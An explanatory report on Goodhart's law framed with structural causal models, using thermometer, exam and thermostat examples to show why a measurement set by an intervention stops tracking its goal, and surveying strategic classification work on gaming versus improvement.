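# Why a proxy stops tracking its goal when an agent sets the measurement

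## Goals, measurements and causal models

A thermometer is normally a good guide to fever because body heat determines its reading. A child who wants to stay home from school can hold the thermometer against a lamp. This raises the reading without changing the child's temperature, because the reading now depends on the heat of the lamp.

A number that stands in for something harder to observe can stop tracking it once people use the number to guide their decisions. Schools judge teaching by test scores, central banks have steered economies by the quantity of money, and developers train AI systems on scores for their behaviour. Each number is useful because it usually moves with the thing that matters. Whether it continues to do so when someone tries to change it depends on what caused the two to move together. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles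 Goodhart. It can be analysed with causal modelling, a field that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces to the 1920s and especially to the biologist Sewall Wright.

### Goals and proxies

The goal, G, is the quantity someone cares about, such as the child's temperature. A proxy is a variable people use in place of the goal because it is easier to observe.

Some proxies are causes of the goal. If a runner uses her weekly kilometres as a proxy for fitness and runs more to raise the count, her fitness will also rise, at least for a while. Other proxies are effects of the goal. For example, a thermometer reading depends on body temperature, and an exam mark depends on what a pupil knows. Sometimes the proxy and the goal merely share a cause. Stained fingers are correlated with lung disease because smoking causes both, but scrubbing the fingers does nothing for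 the lungs.

This report uses "measurement", "reading" and the letter M only for proxies that are effects of the goal. Such a reading can rise in two ways. One is improvement, where the reading rises because the goal has risen, as when a pupil studies, knows more and gets a better mark. The other is tampering, which means changing the reading by a route that does not pass through the goal. A pupil who alters the mark in the register is tampering, and so is the child with the lamp.

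### Structural causal models

Correlation cannot separate these cases, since it has no direction: the reading correlates with the temperature exactly as strongly as the temperature correlates with the reading. A structural causal model has a direction built in. In the formulation of *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), it consists of the observed variables, a set of background variables with a probability distribution, and one function for each observed variable. The function produces the variable's value from its direct causes and its own background term. For a goal and a measurement this comes to two lines:

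G := U_G

M := f(G, U_M)

U_G stands for whatever makes one child warmer than another, and U_M for whatever makes the thermometer err, such as a weak battery or a badly placed tip. In the simplest case, U_G and U_M are independent. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left, like an assignment in a computer program. If M := G + N, where N is the error, the values also satisfy G = M − N. But the model doesn't include G := M − N, because the thermometer's reading and its error don't produce the child's temperature.

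The model's graph has an arrow into each variable from every observed variable in its equation. Here the graph is G → M, so G is a parent of M. A variable's descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards, so M is a descendant of G but not the reverse. For convenience, the encyclopedia also counts every variable as a descendant of itself. No chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

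The observational distribution describes the pairs of G and M that an observer would record if nobody interfered. Repeatedly drawing the background terms and computing G and M from the equations produces pairs that follow this distribution.

An intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(M = m), replaces the equation for M with M := m and leaves every other equation alone. This removes the arrows into M from the graph, so the intervention can change only M and its descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat is cooked depends on the flame. With the gas connected, the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone then sets the flame to low by some outside means,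 the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high because the flame does not appear in its equation.

This kind of intervention is hard, meaning that M no longer depends on any of its former causes. Much real interference leaves some of that dependence in place. The encyclopedia's example is a study that gives parolees regular cash payments to find out whether more income leads to less reoffending. The payments shift each parolee's income, which still depends on work, savings and family. Interference that shifts readings in this way, or replaces only some of them, is a partial intervention.

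The claim that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged is a substantial assumption about the world. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field's main formal frameworks, notes that structural models emphasise this invariance of mechanisms. The lamp satisfies the assumption well enough, since it heats the thermometer and does nothing to the child. Running up and down the stairs for twenty minutes would not, because exercise warms the body too. The philosopher James Woodward, whose account the encyclopedia reports, adds that the intervening process should operate independently of the other variables in the model. Researchers try to achieve this independence when they flip a coin to decide which patients get a drug.

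### Seeing a high reading and making one

Suppose that 10% of the children in a school have a fever, and that the thermometer reads high for 95% of the children with a fever and for 5% of those without. Out of 1,000 children, 100 have a fever, and 95 of them get a high reading. Of the 900 others, 45 get a high reading as well. That makes 140 high readings, 95 of them from feverish children:

P(fever | high) = 95 / 140 ≈ 68%

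A nurse who sees a high reading should therefore raise her estimate of the chance of fever from 10% to 68%. If the reading is low, she should lower her estimate to about 0.6%, since only 5 of the 860 children with low readings have a fever.

Now hold all 1,000 thermometers against a lamp. Every reading is high, and 100 children have a fever, as before:

P(fever | do(high)) = 10%

Seeing a high reading picks out a group of children among whom fever is common. Making the reading high picks out nobody.

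The two expressions look alike, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that do(high) is not an event in the original probability space, so the second expression is not a conditional probability in the ordinary sense. Conditioning on a high reading takes the existing population and discards every child with a low reading. Intervening means generating a new population from an altered set of equations and then counting within it.

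*Generative Flow Networks* (2025), which covers methods for learning causal structure from data, makes the same point with a barometer. Pushing the needle towards higher pressure doesn't change the weather. One may infer from this result that the causal arrow runs from the weather to the needle.

When a proxy and its goal share a cause, observing the proxy also differs from setting it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman has an occasional potassium deficiency that makes her likely both to eat a banana and to suffer a migraine. She gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and on about 12% of the days when she does not. If she sets her banana-eating by intervention, the chance of a migraine is 26% whether or not she eats one. Giving up bananas would therefore not help, though someone who knew only the first two figures might recommend it. The goal responds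 in the same way to a proxy that someone has set and to one that arose by itself only when the proxy is a cause of the goal and nothing else connects the two.

### Dependence and correlation

Two variables are independent if, for every pair of values, the probability of both occurring together equals the product of their separate probabilities. Learning the value of one then doesn't change the probabilities of the other's values. Otherwise the variables are dependent. In the school, 9.5% of the children have both a fever and a high reading. If the two were independent, the figure would be 10% of 14%, or 1.4%.

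Correlation is a narrower notion. It is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it lies between −1 and 1 and is defined only if both variables vary. It measures how closely the pairs of values lie along a straight line. With fever and a high reading each coded as 1 and their absence as 0, the correlation in the school is about 0.78.

Variables with a nonzero correlation are always dependent, but dependent variables can have a correlation of zero. Let G be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, for a patient who is too cold, normal or too hot, and let a crude alarm show M = G². The correlation is exactly zero, because the cold cases cancel the hot ones. Yet the alarm reads 0 only when the patient's temperature is normal, and 1 only when it is not. The encyclopedia uses "correlated" to mean "dependent", while a statistician who quotes a coefficient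 means the linear quantity. The difference matters for decoupling, the full or partial loss of the dependence between reading and goal. If the dependence disappears entirely, so does any correlation, but the correlation can drop to zero while the reading and the goal remain dependent.

The simplest measurement with a numerical scale is the goal plus an error:

M = G + N

Suppose M = G + N, where G has variance 1 and the error N is independent of G with variance 0.25. Then M has variance 1.25, and its covariance with G is 1 because N is independent of G. The correlation between G and M is therefore 1 / √1.25, or about 0.89, so most people would consider M a good measure of G.

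Assume also that G and N are normally distributed with mean zero. An observer who sees a reading of 2 should expect a goal of 1.6, because a high reading usually includes a positive error. If someone sets the reading to 2, the best guess for the goal is its mean, 0.

No amount of passive observation could have established that second figure. A rival model reverses the arrow, so that M has variance 1.25 and no causes in the model, and G := 0.8M + E, where E is an independent, normally distributed error with variance 0.2. This model produces the same joint distribution, including the correlation of 0.89, but in it setting M to 2 raises the expected goal to 1.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a general result that, when the equations are linear and the errors are normal, the only information the distribution contains about the graph is the pattern of dependence and independence,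 which does not settle the direction of the arrow between two variables. (The direction can sometimes be inferred when the errors are not normal.) We know the direction for a thermometer because we know how thermometers work. With a less familiar proxy, a correlation of 0.89 is compatible with both complete success and complete failure for someone who tries to improve the goal by raising the proxy.

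### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. Monetary measures had already broken down after central banks adopted them as targets, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference volume in 1976, lists Goodhart's paper as the first reference to what later became Goodhart's law.

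Most people know a later version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The original is closer to the causal point because it describes what happens to an observed regularity when someone tries to use it for control. This is very nearly the contrast between the observational distribution and an intervention.

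Neither wording identifies a mechanism, and there are several. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy that optimisation brings about, and they distinguish four:

- Regressional: whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky errors, so the goal falls short of the reading.
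- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy, the relationship that held in the ordinary range may no longer hold, as when the wind is too strong for the gauge.
- Causal: the person using the proxy intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the relationship.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, causes the collapse.

The standard example, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model with numbers added, is enough to show the regressional effect. The shortfall from 2 to 1.6 appears even though nobody has touched the thermometer. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, in which someone keeps the cases whose reading exceeds a threshold and drops the rest. Such selection is a form of seeing. Causal effects require someone to set the reading.

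The adversarial category overlaps with the others because it depends on who acts, not on how the link breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this. They class a teacher who changes grades as a case of causal Goodhart, in the form they call metric manipulation, provided the teacher is also the person relying on the grades. If the teacher answers to somebody else, they treat the case as one with several agents. Both labels fit the child with the lamp, who manipulates a metric that a parent relies on. The statistics of the reading and the temperature are the same whoever holds the thermometer, as long as the same readings get the same treatment.

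*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* observes that the four-way list separates the cases without fully formalising them. For metric manipulation, at least, we can fill this gap in a few lines by using the definition of do(M = m) to show that a measurement loses its link to the goal when someone sets it from outside.

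## Why setting a measurement cuts its link to the goal

Before anyone interferes, the joint distribution of goal and reading is a product of two factors:

P(g, m) = P(g) P(m | g)

For any two variables, the joint distribution P(g, m) equals both P(g) P(m | g) and P(m) P(g | m). In the causal model G → M, each factor of the first product describes one mechanism. P(g) comes from the equation G := U_G, which describes how temperature varies between children. P(m | g) comes from M := f(G, U_M), which describes how a temperature produces a reading.

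The intervention do(M = m) replaces the equation for M and leaves the equation for G alone. The factor P(m | g) drops out, because the temperature no longer has any part in producing the reading. The factor P(g) stays:

P(g | do(M = m)) = P(g)

So every value of the goal is exactly as probable after someone sets the reading as it was before, whatever number they choose.

An observer who merely sees the reading m uses Bayes' rule instead:

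P(g | m) = P(g) × P(m | g) / P(m)

The observer learns from a reading only through the ratio P(m | g) / P(m), which compares how often the reading m occurs at the goal value g with how often it occurs overall. In the school where 10% of the children have a fever, a high reading has probability 0.95 for a feverish child and 0.14 for a child picked at random. The ratio is about 6.8, which raises the chance of fever from 10% to 68%. Once a lamp makes every thermometer read high, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of fever stays at 10%.

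The standard example, M = G + N, behaves the same way. Observing M = m moves the expected goal from 0 to 0.8m and cuts its variance from 1 to 0.2. Setting M to m, written do(M = m), leaves the expected goal at 0 and its variance at 1 for every m.

### What exactly vanishes

Whether the correlation falls to zero depends on how the agent sets the readings. If the agent sets every reading to the same value, M has no variance, and the correlation is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

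An intervention can also give different cases different readings. Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Structure Learning*, allow the forced value to be random as well as fixed. Write Z for the forced value and q for its distribution. If Z is independent of G, the joint distribution after the intervention is

P(g) q(m)

This joint distribution is a product of one factor for the goal and one for the reading, so the two are independent. In the standard example, suppose someone replaces each reading with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.25. The readings have the same mean and spread as before, so nobody could detect the change from the readings alone. But their correlation with the goal has dropped from 0.89 to 0.

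Whether the agent sets the measurement to a fixed value or a random one, the reading carries no information about the goal. Mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is defined in both cases, and in the standard example it falls from 1.16 bits to 0. This is a stronger result than zero correlation, since the crude alarm M = G² had zero correlation with the goal but was still informative about it. When a reading is independent of the goal, every function of that reading is independent of the goal too.

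A correlation can also shrink while the goal improves. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that this happens when cases are selected by a threshold on the reading, the goal and the error are normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error. In this "benign" case, raising the threshold drives the correlation among the remaining cases towards zero while their expected goal grows without limit. In the standard example, the correlation among cases with readings above 4 is only about 0.43, but their average goal is 3.4. If someone instead sets every reading to a random value above 4, the correlation and the average goal are both 0. A weak correlation among high readings is therefore poor evidence that anyone has tampered with them.

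### Removing the arrows

The graph gives the same result with less algebra. An intervention removes every arrow into the variable it sets. G → M has only one arrow, so setting M removes the only connection between the goal and the measurement.

For larger graphs, Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, uses a rule called d-separation to tell which variables are independent. The rule depends on the paths between two variables, where a path is any series of connected arrows, whichever way they point. A collider is a variable on the path at which two arrowheads meet, like C in A → C ← B. As long as nobody conditions on anything, a path that contains a collider carries no dependence, so two variables are independent if every path between them contains one. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank will both stop a car from starting, but this doesn't make cars with flat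 batteries any more likely to have empty tanks.

Let M be any descendant of G. If we remove every arrow into M, any path from M to G must start with an arrow pointing away from M. If all the later arrows also pointed away from M, G would be a descendant of M. That is impossible, because M is already a descendant of G and the graph has no loops. So at least one arrow on the path must point back towards M, and the first one that does meets the arrow before it head to head, forming a collider. Since every path between M and G contains a collider, M and G are independent.

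A chain shows what this means in practice. Let G be the child's temperature, X the temperature of the thermometer's tip, and M the number on the display, so that the graph is G → X → M and

P(g, x, m) = P(g) P(x | g) P(m | x)

Faking the display deletes the last factor and leaves P(g) P(x | g). The display is then useless, but the tip's temperature still depends on the child's. Holding a lamp against the tip deletes the middle factor instead and leaves P(g) P(m | x). Neither the tip nor the display then tracks the child's temperature, but an engineer who tested the thermometer would find nothing wrong with it, because the display still tracks the tip as accurately as before.

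The graphical argument requires only that G is not a descendant of M. It holds even if G does not cause M, or if the two have a common cause. Suppose a hot bath, H, warms both the child and the thermometer. The joint distribution is then P(h) P(g | h) P(m | g, h). Deleting the factor for M and summing over h again gives P(g). *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) warns that when some variables are hidden, the observed data may not determine the effect of an intervention. That problem doesn't arise here, because the answer is the goal's original distribution.

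### The general formula and its history

All these calculations are instances of one formula. In a graph without loops whose background terms are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Deleting a variable's factor and putting the chosen value into the remaining factors gives the distribution after an intervention on that variable. If the value is set at random, the distribution it is drawn from replaces the deleted factor. Heinze-Deml and colleagues list three names for the result: the g-formula (James Robins, 1986), the manipulated density (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines) and the truncated factorisation (Pearl).

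Pearl credits the idea of wiping out an equation to the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who proposed it in 1960. He says that he and Spirtes' group worked out in 1993 what it means for graphs. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines prove a version they call the Manipulation Theorem. They remark that experimenters had tacitly relied on it innumerable times, though nobody seemed to have stated it.

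They illustrate this with a ban on smoking in a population where drinking influences smoking and both influence cancer. If the ban is completely effective and doesn't affect drinking, the arrow from drinking to smoking disappears, since nobody smokes however much they drink. A policy that only makes smoking less likely would leave that arrow in place. Similarly, smoking still depends on income under a cigarette tax but not under a ban.

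Spirtes and colleagues also reach the result by a different route, which needs no new kind of probability. They add the policy to the graph as a variable of its own. For the thermometer, this means a switch L for the lamp, with an arrow from L to M. When the lamp is on, every thermometer reads high, so a high reading tells the nurse nothing that she didn't already know from the lamp. The lamp is also on or off regardless of who is ill. Ordinary conditioning therefore gives

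P(fever | lamp on, high) = P(fever | lamp on) = P(fever) = 10%

Unlike do(high) in the original model, "lamp on" is an ordinary event that the nurse can condition on. If she doesn't know about the lamp, she mistakenly uses the 68% that applies to "lamp off".

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that whoever sets the reading chooses its value without regard to the goal or anything correlated with the goal. For random settings, *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013) explicitly requires the values to be independent of the observational variables. If this condition fails, the joint distribution after the intervention is not the product P(g) q(m). For example, a parent who writes down a false reading only when the child looks ill breaks the condition.

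The intervention must also act only on the reading, or P(g) may change along with P(m | g). Spirtes and colleagues explain blind and double-blind trials as attempts to manipulate only the treatment. Heinze-Deml and colleagues mention experiments that disable one gene but turn out to affect others. They handle this by modeling such an experiment as a simultaneous intervention on every gene it directly affects.

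Finally, the reading must not act on the goal. If it did, the factor for the goal would be P(g | m), and setting M would change the goal. A thermostat fails this condition, and so does the Watt governor, a steam-engine regulator that *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* uses to study proxies in feedback loops.

All three conditions are reasonable for a child with a lamp. But no table of past temperatures and readings can confirm them, because they concern who interferes and the physical route the interference takes.

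### Other effects of the goal

Intervening on one reading does not change the goal's other effects. If each child in the school also has a second thermometer, W, with the same error rates as the first and independent errors, the joint distribution is P(g) P(m | g) P(w | g). Setting the first reading deletes the factor P(m | g) but leaves P(w | g) unchanged, so the second thermometer is as informative as before.

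A nurse who knows about the lamp should ignore the first thermometer and rely on the second. One who doesn't know will combine the two, and her estimates will be too high:

| Second thermometer | Chance of fever if both readings are genuine | Chance of fever if the lamp set the first one |
|---|---|---|
| High | 98% | 68% |
| Low | 10% | 0.6% |

In both rows the first thermometer reads high. When the second reads low, the uninformed nurse lets the two readings cancel and goes back to the 10% she started from. But the low reading is the only real evidence she has, and it nearly rules out a fever.

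Other effects of the goal can also help detect tampering. The lamp raises only one of the two readings that a real fever would raise. Zapzalka et al. (2025), in *Disentangling Misreporting from Genuine Adaptation in Strategic Settings*, base a statistical method on a similar asymmetry. A genuine change in a feature of a person affects whatever is causally downstream of it, but a false report of the change does not. They estimate the amount of misreporting by comparing the feature's apparent downstream effects in possibly manipulated data with its effects in unmanipulated data, and they apply the method to records from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. This kind of check works only if the person tampering has left at least one effect of the goal alone.

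### Setting something other than the reading

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart effects into three cases, according to which variable someone sets. In metric manipulation, it is the proxy itself. In an intermediary intervention, it is a variable on the causal chain from goal to proxy. In a shared cause intervention, it is a variable that influences both goal and proxy. They state the outcome of each case without deriving it, but each outcome follows from the truncated factorisation.

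The following table works through a small linear model of each case and of a fourth case in which someone sets a cause of the goal. Every variable starts with a mean of 0, all errors are independent, and in each row someone sets one variable to 2.

| Variable set to 2 | Model | Mean of proxy afterwards | Mean of goal afterwards | Correlation before | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
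| The proxy, M | M := G + N; variances: G 1, N 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0.89 | undefined |
| An intermediary, X | X := G + N₁, M := X + N₂; variances: G 1, N₁ and N₂ 0.125 each | 2 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| A shared cause, X | G := X + E₁, M := X + E₂; variances: X 1, E₁ and E₂ 0.25 each | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A cause of the goal, C | G := C + E, M := G + N; variances: C and E 0.5 each, N 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

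The proxy ends up with a mean of 2 in all four cases, so someone who watches only the proxy will see four equal successes, even though the goal has moved in only two of them.

Neither manipulating the metric nor intervening on an intermediary affects the goal. Which of the two an action counts as depends on how much detail the graph contains. The child with the lamp sets the reading if the graph is just G → M, but sets an intermediary if the graph includes the temperature of the thermometer's tip.

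Intervening on a shared cause, X, removes the arrows into X but leaves the arrows from X to the goal and the proxy, so both variables still respond. Fixing X makes their correlation disappear only because X no longer varies, and the variation that remains comes from two unrelated errors. If someone set X at random with its old variance, the correlation would stay at 0.80. By contrast, setting the proxy or an intermediary at random leaves the proxy just as uninformative as fixing it does. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills when pupils sit two correlated tests. The correlation between the tests will probably fall, but they point out that this doesn't make the overall outcome worse than before. The teacher has mainly lost some ability to judge further progress on one test from the other.

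Setting a cause of the goal is improvement in the ordinary sense, as when a doctor gives a feverish child a drug that brings the temperature down. It leaves the equation for M unchanged, so the reading still follows the goal. The correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.82 only because the goal now varies less while the error varies as much as before. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give the general rule that an intervention on any ancestor of a variable affects that variable's distribution, provided that no other hard intervention blocks the path between them. If a pupil studies hard and also alters the mark in the register, the alteration blocks the effect of studying on the mark, so the mark no longer shows what the pupil has learned.

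Even a proxy that does cause the goal can be a bad target. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story in which officials judged Soviet nail factories by the number of nails they made, and the factories responded by making huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number of nails, their size and their strength. More nails would have meant more value if size and strength had stayed the same, so the causal link from proxy to goal was intact, but the factories increased the number by sacrificing size and strength. The proof above doesn't cover this kind of failure, which needs a different remedy. An official could reasonably add size and strength to the target, whereas making the thermometer more precise would not fix the problem with the lamp.

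In these examples a person picks one variable and sets it. A machine learning system usually affects a score less directly, through the input variables it learns from. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that learning on a causal structure without taking it into account leads to a misalignment between the true goal and the proxy. They model the goal, the proxy, the inputs and, where necessary, hidden variables, and distinguish three structures: the familiar confounding factor, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a "cascading" structure adapted from earlier work.

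In the simplest case, with only a goal G and a proxy M, the same joint distribution can arise whether G causes M or M causes G. A system that learns only that distribution therefore has no basis for predicting whether raising M will raise G.

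## When a set measurement still carries information about the goal

The lamp makes the thermometers useless because it heats them all alike, regardless of which children are ill, and because neither the lamp nor the readings affect the children's temperatures. Many other ways of setting a reading depend on the state of the goal or affect it, so the reading can remain informative or the goal can change.

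### Settings that depend on the goal

Suppose the school nurse distrusts the thermometers, so she measures each child's temperature with a perfect instrument and writes the true value in the record. She has overridden the thermometer as completely as the lamp did, but the record now follows the equation M := G, so its correlation with the goal rises from 0.89 to 1.

Her intervention removes the arrow from G to M that ran through the thermometer and adds a new one that runs through her. *General Identification of Dynamic Treatment Regimes Under Interference* (2020) gives the general rule for graphs: remove every arrow into the variable being set, then add an arrow from each variable that the setter's policy uses. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) calls this a conditional intervention. If r(m | g) is the probability that the setter chooses the reading m when the goal is g, the joint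 distribution becomes

P(g) r(m | g)

Summing over m still gives P(g), so the nurse, like the lamp, doesn't change the children's temperatures. But the reading now carries information about the goal whenever r(m | g) varies with g. This can happen even if the setter doesn't know the goal. The parent who falsifies readings only when the child looks ill is responding to an effect of the temperature, so the graph is G → looks → M.

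A setting that depends on the goal can also weaken the correlation or reverse it. Suppose five pupils take a test without error, and their knowledge earns them 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The pass mark is 50. Their teacher leaves the passing marks alone and raises the two failing ones:

| New value of the failing marks | Marks in the register | Correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Not raised | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 1 |
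| 50 | 50, 50, 50, 60, 70 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 60, 60, 50, 60, 70 | 0.45 |
| 70 | 70, 70, 50, 60, 70 | −0.18 |
| 80 | 80, 80, 50, 60, 70 | −0.49 |

The pupils' knowledge is the same in every row. In the last row, an inspector who trusts the register will think the two weakest pupils are the best. An inspector who knows the teacher's rule can read the register almost perfectly, because a mark of 80 means 30 or 40 and every other mark is genuine. For that inspector, the marks carry 1.92 bits of information about a pupil's knowledge, compared with 2.32 bits before the teacher changed them.

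### When the reading acts on the goal

A thermostat's reading depends on the room's temperature and controls the heater, which warms the room, so the graph contains a loop. We can remove the loop by indexing each variable by time, so that the current reading affects the temperature a few minutes later.

Let D be the temperature the room would have without heating, and suppose that the heater adds nine degrees for every degree by which the reading falls short of 20. Once the room has settled,

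G = D + 9 × (20 − M)

If the thermometer is accurate, M equals G. The room settles at 19 degrees when D is 10 and at 18 degrees when D is 0. If D is 10 and someone holds the thermostat's sensor at 20 degrees with a lamp, the heater switches off and the room cools to 10 degrees. If they hold the sensor at 18 degrees with a cold pack instead, the room heats up to 28.

Before the interference, the reading matched the room temperature exactly. Afterwards, each extra degree on the sensor makes the room nine degrees colder. If someone sets the sensor at random between 17 and 20 degrees, and D has a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between the reading and the room temperature is about −0.84. The reading still predicts the room temperature, but anyone who raises it to warm the room will cool the room instead.

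Feedback also makes observational correlations hard to interpret. This thermostat lets a tenth of any change in D through to the room, whereas a perfect one would hold the room constant. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) calls the perfect case "Friedman's thermostat", after the economist Milton Friedman, who used the analogy for a central bank controlling the money supply. An observer would see the furnace setting and the outdoor temperature move in opposite directions, and the indoor temperature correlate with neither, though both affect it. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that this is normal in control systems, because their function is to hold a variable steady against disturbances. The pattern also persists when the system's parameters change. So a lack of correlation between two variables in a feedback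 loop doesn't show that they are causally unconnected.

Exam marks may also affect what they measure, for example if a pupil with a falsely high mark gets into a better school and learns more there.

### Actions that move both

Suppose a hospital wants warmer nurseries. The goal is the temperature at the cot, but the thermometer hangs above the radiator. Turning up the radiator warms the cot by one degree but raises the reading by two, one because the room is warmer and one because the radiator heats the thermometer directly. The graph has arrows from the radiator to the cot's temperature, from the cot's temperature to the reading, and from the radiator directly to the reading.

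If the staff do this in every nursery, and temperatures vary between nurseries as in the standard example, the correlation stays at 0.89, because adding a constant to a variable doesn't affect its correlations. The reading still ranks the nurseries as well as before. But the readings rise by 2 degrees on average, so someone who applies the old relationship will conclude that the cots are 1.6 degrees warmer, when they are only 1 degree warmer. They can't tell from the correlation or the size of the rise how much the cots have warmed.

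### Actions that reach the reading only through the goal

An action A that affects the reading only through the goal (A → G → M) is improvement. Suppose a medicine cures half of the feverish children in the school, so that 50 out of 1,000 have a fever instead of 100. If the thermometers are as accurate as before, the children with a fever produce 47.5 high readings on average, and so do the children without one. A child with a high reading now has a 50% chance of having a fever, down from 68%.

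A high reading is weaker evidence of fever only because fever has become rarer, so a nurse who still uses the old figure will overestimate the chance of fever. Even a pure improvement can make a prediction rule outdated.

### Gaming and improvement in strategic classification

Computer scientists call the study of these cases strategic classification. An institution such as a bank uses a rule to classify people, and the people change their features (the facts the rule uses) to get a better result. Much of the early work treated all such changes as attempts to game the rule.

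*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) separates gaming from improvement by combining two models. In the agent model, each person picks the change that gives the largest benefit from the rule after subtracting the burden of making it. The causal model treats that change as an intervention and gives the outcome this person would have had under it, given the features she started with. The improvement a rule produces is the average outcome after people respond minus the average before. The rule incentivises improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise.

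Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people more skilled, applicants who contribute more will become better engineers. If skilled people merely tend to contribute more, then contributions are a measurement of skill in the sense used here, and making more of them won't change an applicant's skill.

The definition classifies rules by their average effect, but the distinction between tampering and improvement applies to single actions, so the two don't match exactly. For example, a test that leads one pupil in ten to study and the other nine to cheat still counts as incentivising improvement if average knowledge rises.

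Nor does it follow that rewarding a measurement always leads to gaming. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, consider a chain in which a cause C raises the goal G and the goal raises a measurement M:

C → G → M, with M := αG + N

Suppose an institution rewards only the measurement M. People can push C by an amount a, which raises the goal by the same amount, or push M directly by an amount b, and the total effort is a² + b². The reading rises by αa + b, so people raise it most for a given effort by making a exactly α times as large as b. If α is 3, 90% of their effort goes into the route through the goal. If α is 1/3, 10% does. A thermometer fails as a target because people can easily heat it directly with a lamp. Yan and colleagues give the example of recommendation letters for doctoral students, which are an effect of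 research ability. Applicants have trouble altering the letters directly, so becoming a better researcher may be the most efficient way to get a good one.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules for improvement involves solving a causal inference problem. Their result concerns a procedure that takes any joint distribution of features and outcomes, along with the costs of changing each feature, and either returns a rule that leads people to improve or reports that none exists.

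Such a procedure could discover the direction of a causal arrow. Suppose open-source contributions and skill are directly linked, and skill is the outcome. People can change their contributions without effort, but any other change takes too much effort to be worthwhile. If contributions cause skill, some rule will improve skill, and the procedure must find one. If skill causes contributions instead, no rule can work, so the procedure must report failure. Repeating this for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph.

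But observational data do not generally determine those directions, as the standard example showed, so no procedure that uses only the distribution and the costs can succeed in every case.

The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This assumption is usually reasonable, but Miller and colleagues give a counterexample that amounts to betting on a fair coin. The size of the stake affects how much the gambler wins or loses, but no stake raises the average winnings above zero.

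The theorem still allows for good incentives. Miller and colleagues say that their results are not "hardness results per se", because experiments and background knowledge can supply what the observational data lack. An institution can also experiment with its own rules. Yan and colleagues show that, for some kinds of cost, an institution with n features can recover the whole graph by deploying n rules in turn and observing how people respond. When all equations and costs are linear, it can find the best trade-offs between accuracy and improvement in at most 2n deployments, without recovering the graph.

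Ordinary retraining may have a similar effect. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that finds two predictors of applicants' success, their school grades and the make of car their parents drive on visiting day. If the university gives weight to cars, families will rent expensive ones, the correlation between cars and success will weaken, and the next admissions formula will give cars less weight. If it gives weight to grades, applicants will study, do better at university and strengthen the case for grades. This works only when people really change the feature rather than fake it. Someone who cheats in an exam raises the mark without learning anything, so cheating can make even a useful feature look worthless. The university must also measure how its students eventually do, and avoiding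 that measurement is often the reason for using a proxy.

Miller and colleagues add that people usually regard gaming as bad and improvement as good, and usually judge from the standpoint of whoever operates the system. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over a rule that affects them. The causal distinction between gaming and improvement doesn't determine whether gaming is wrong. A patient who exaggerates her pain because a clinic's questionnaire underrates her illness is tampering with a measurement, but she may still be right to do it.

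### Rules under which people do both

Work from 2026 increasingly models people who can game and improve at once. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, describe a person with a true attribute X who can put in honest effort a⁺ and gaming effort a⁻. The institution sees only the total:

Z = X + a⁺ + a⁻

Honest effort raises the attribute to X + a⁺, while gaming raises only Z. Assuming that gaming takes less effort per unit, a person who thinks only about the next test will always game. Over a series of tests, however, a person keeps part of what she has learned but must repeat the gaming each time.

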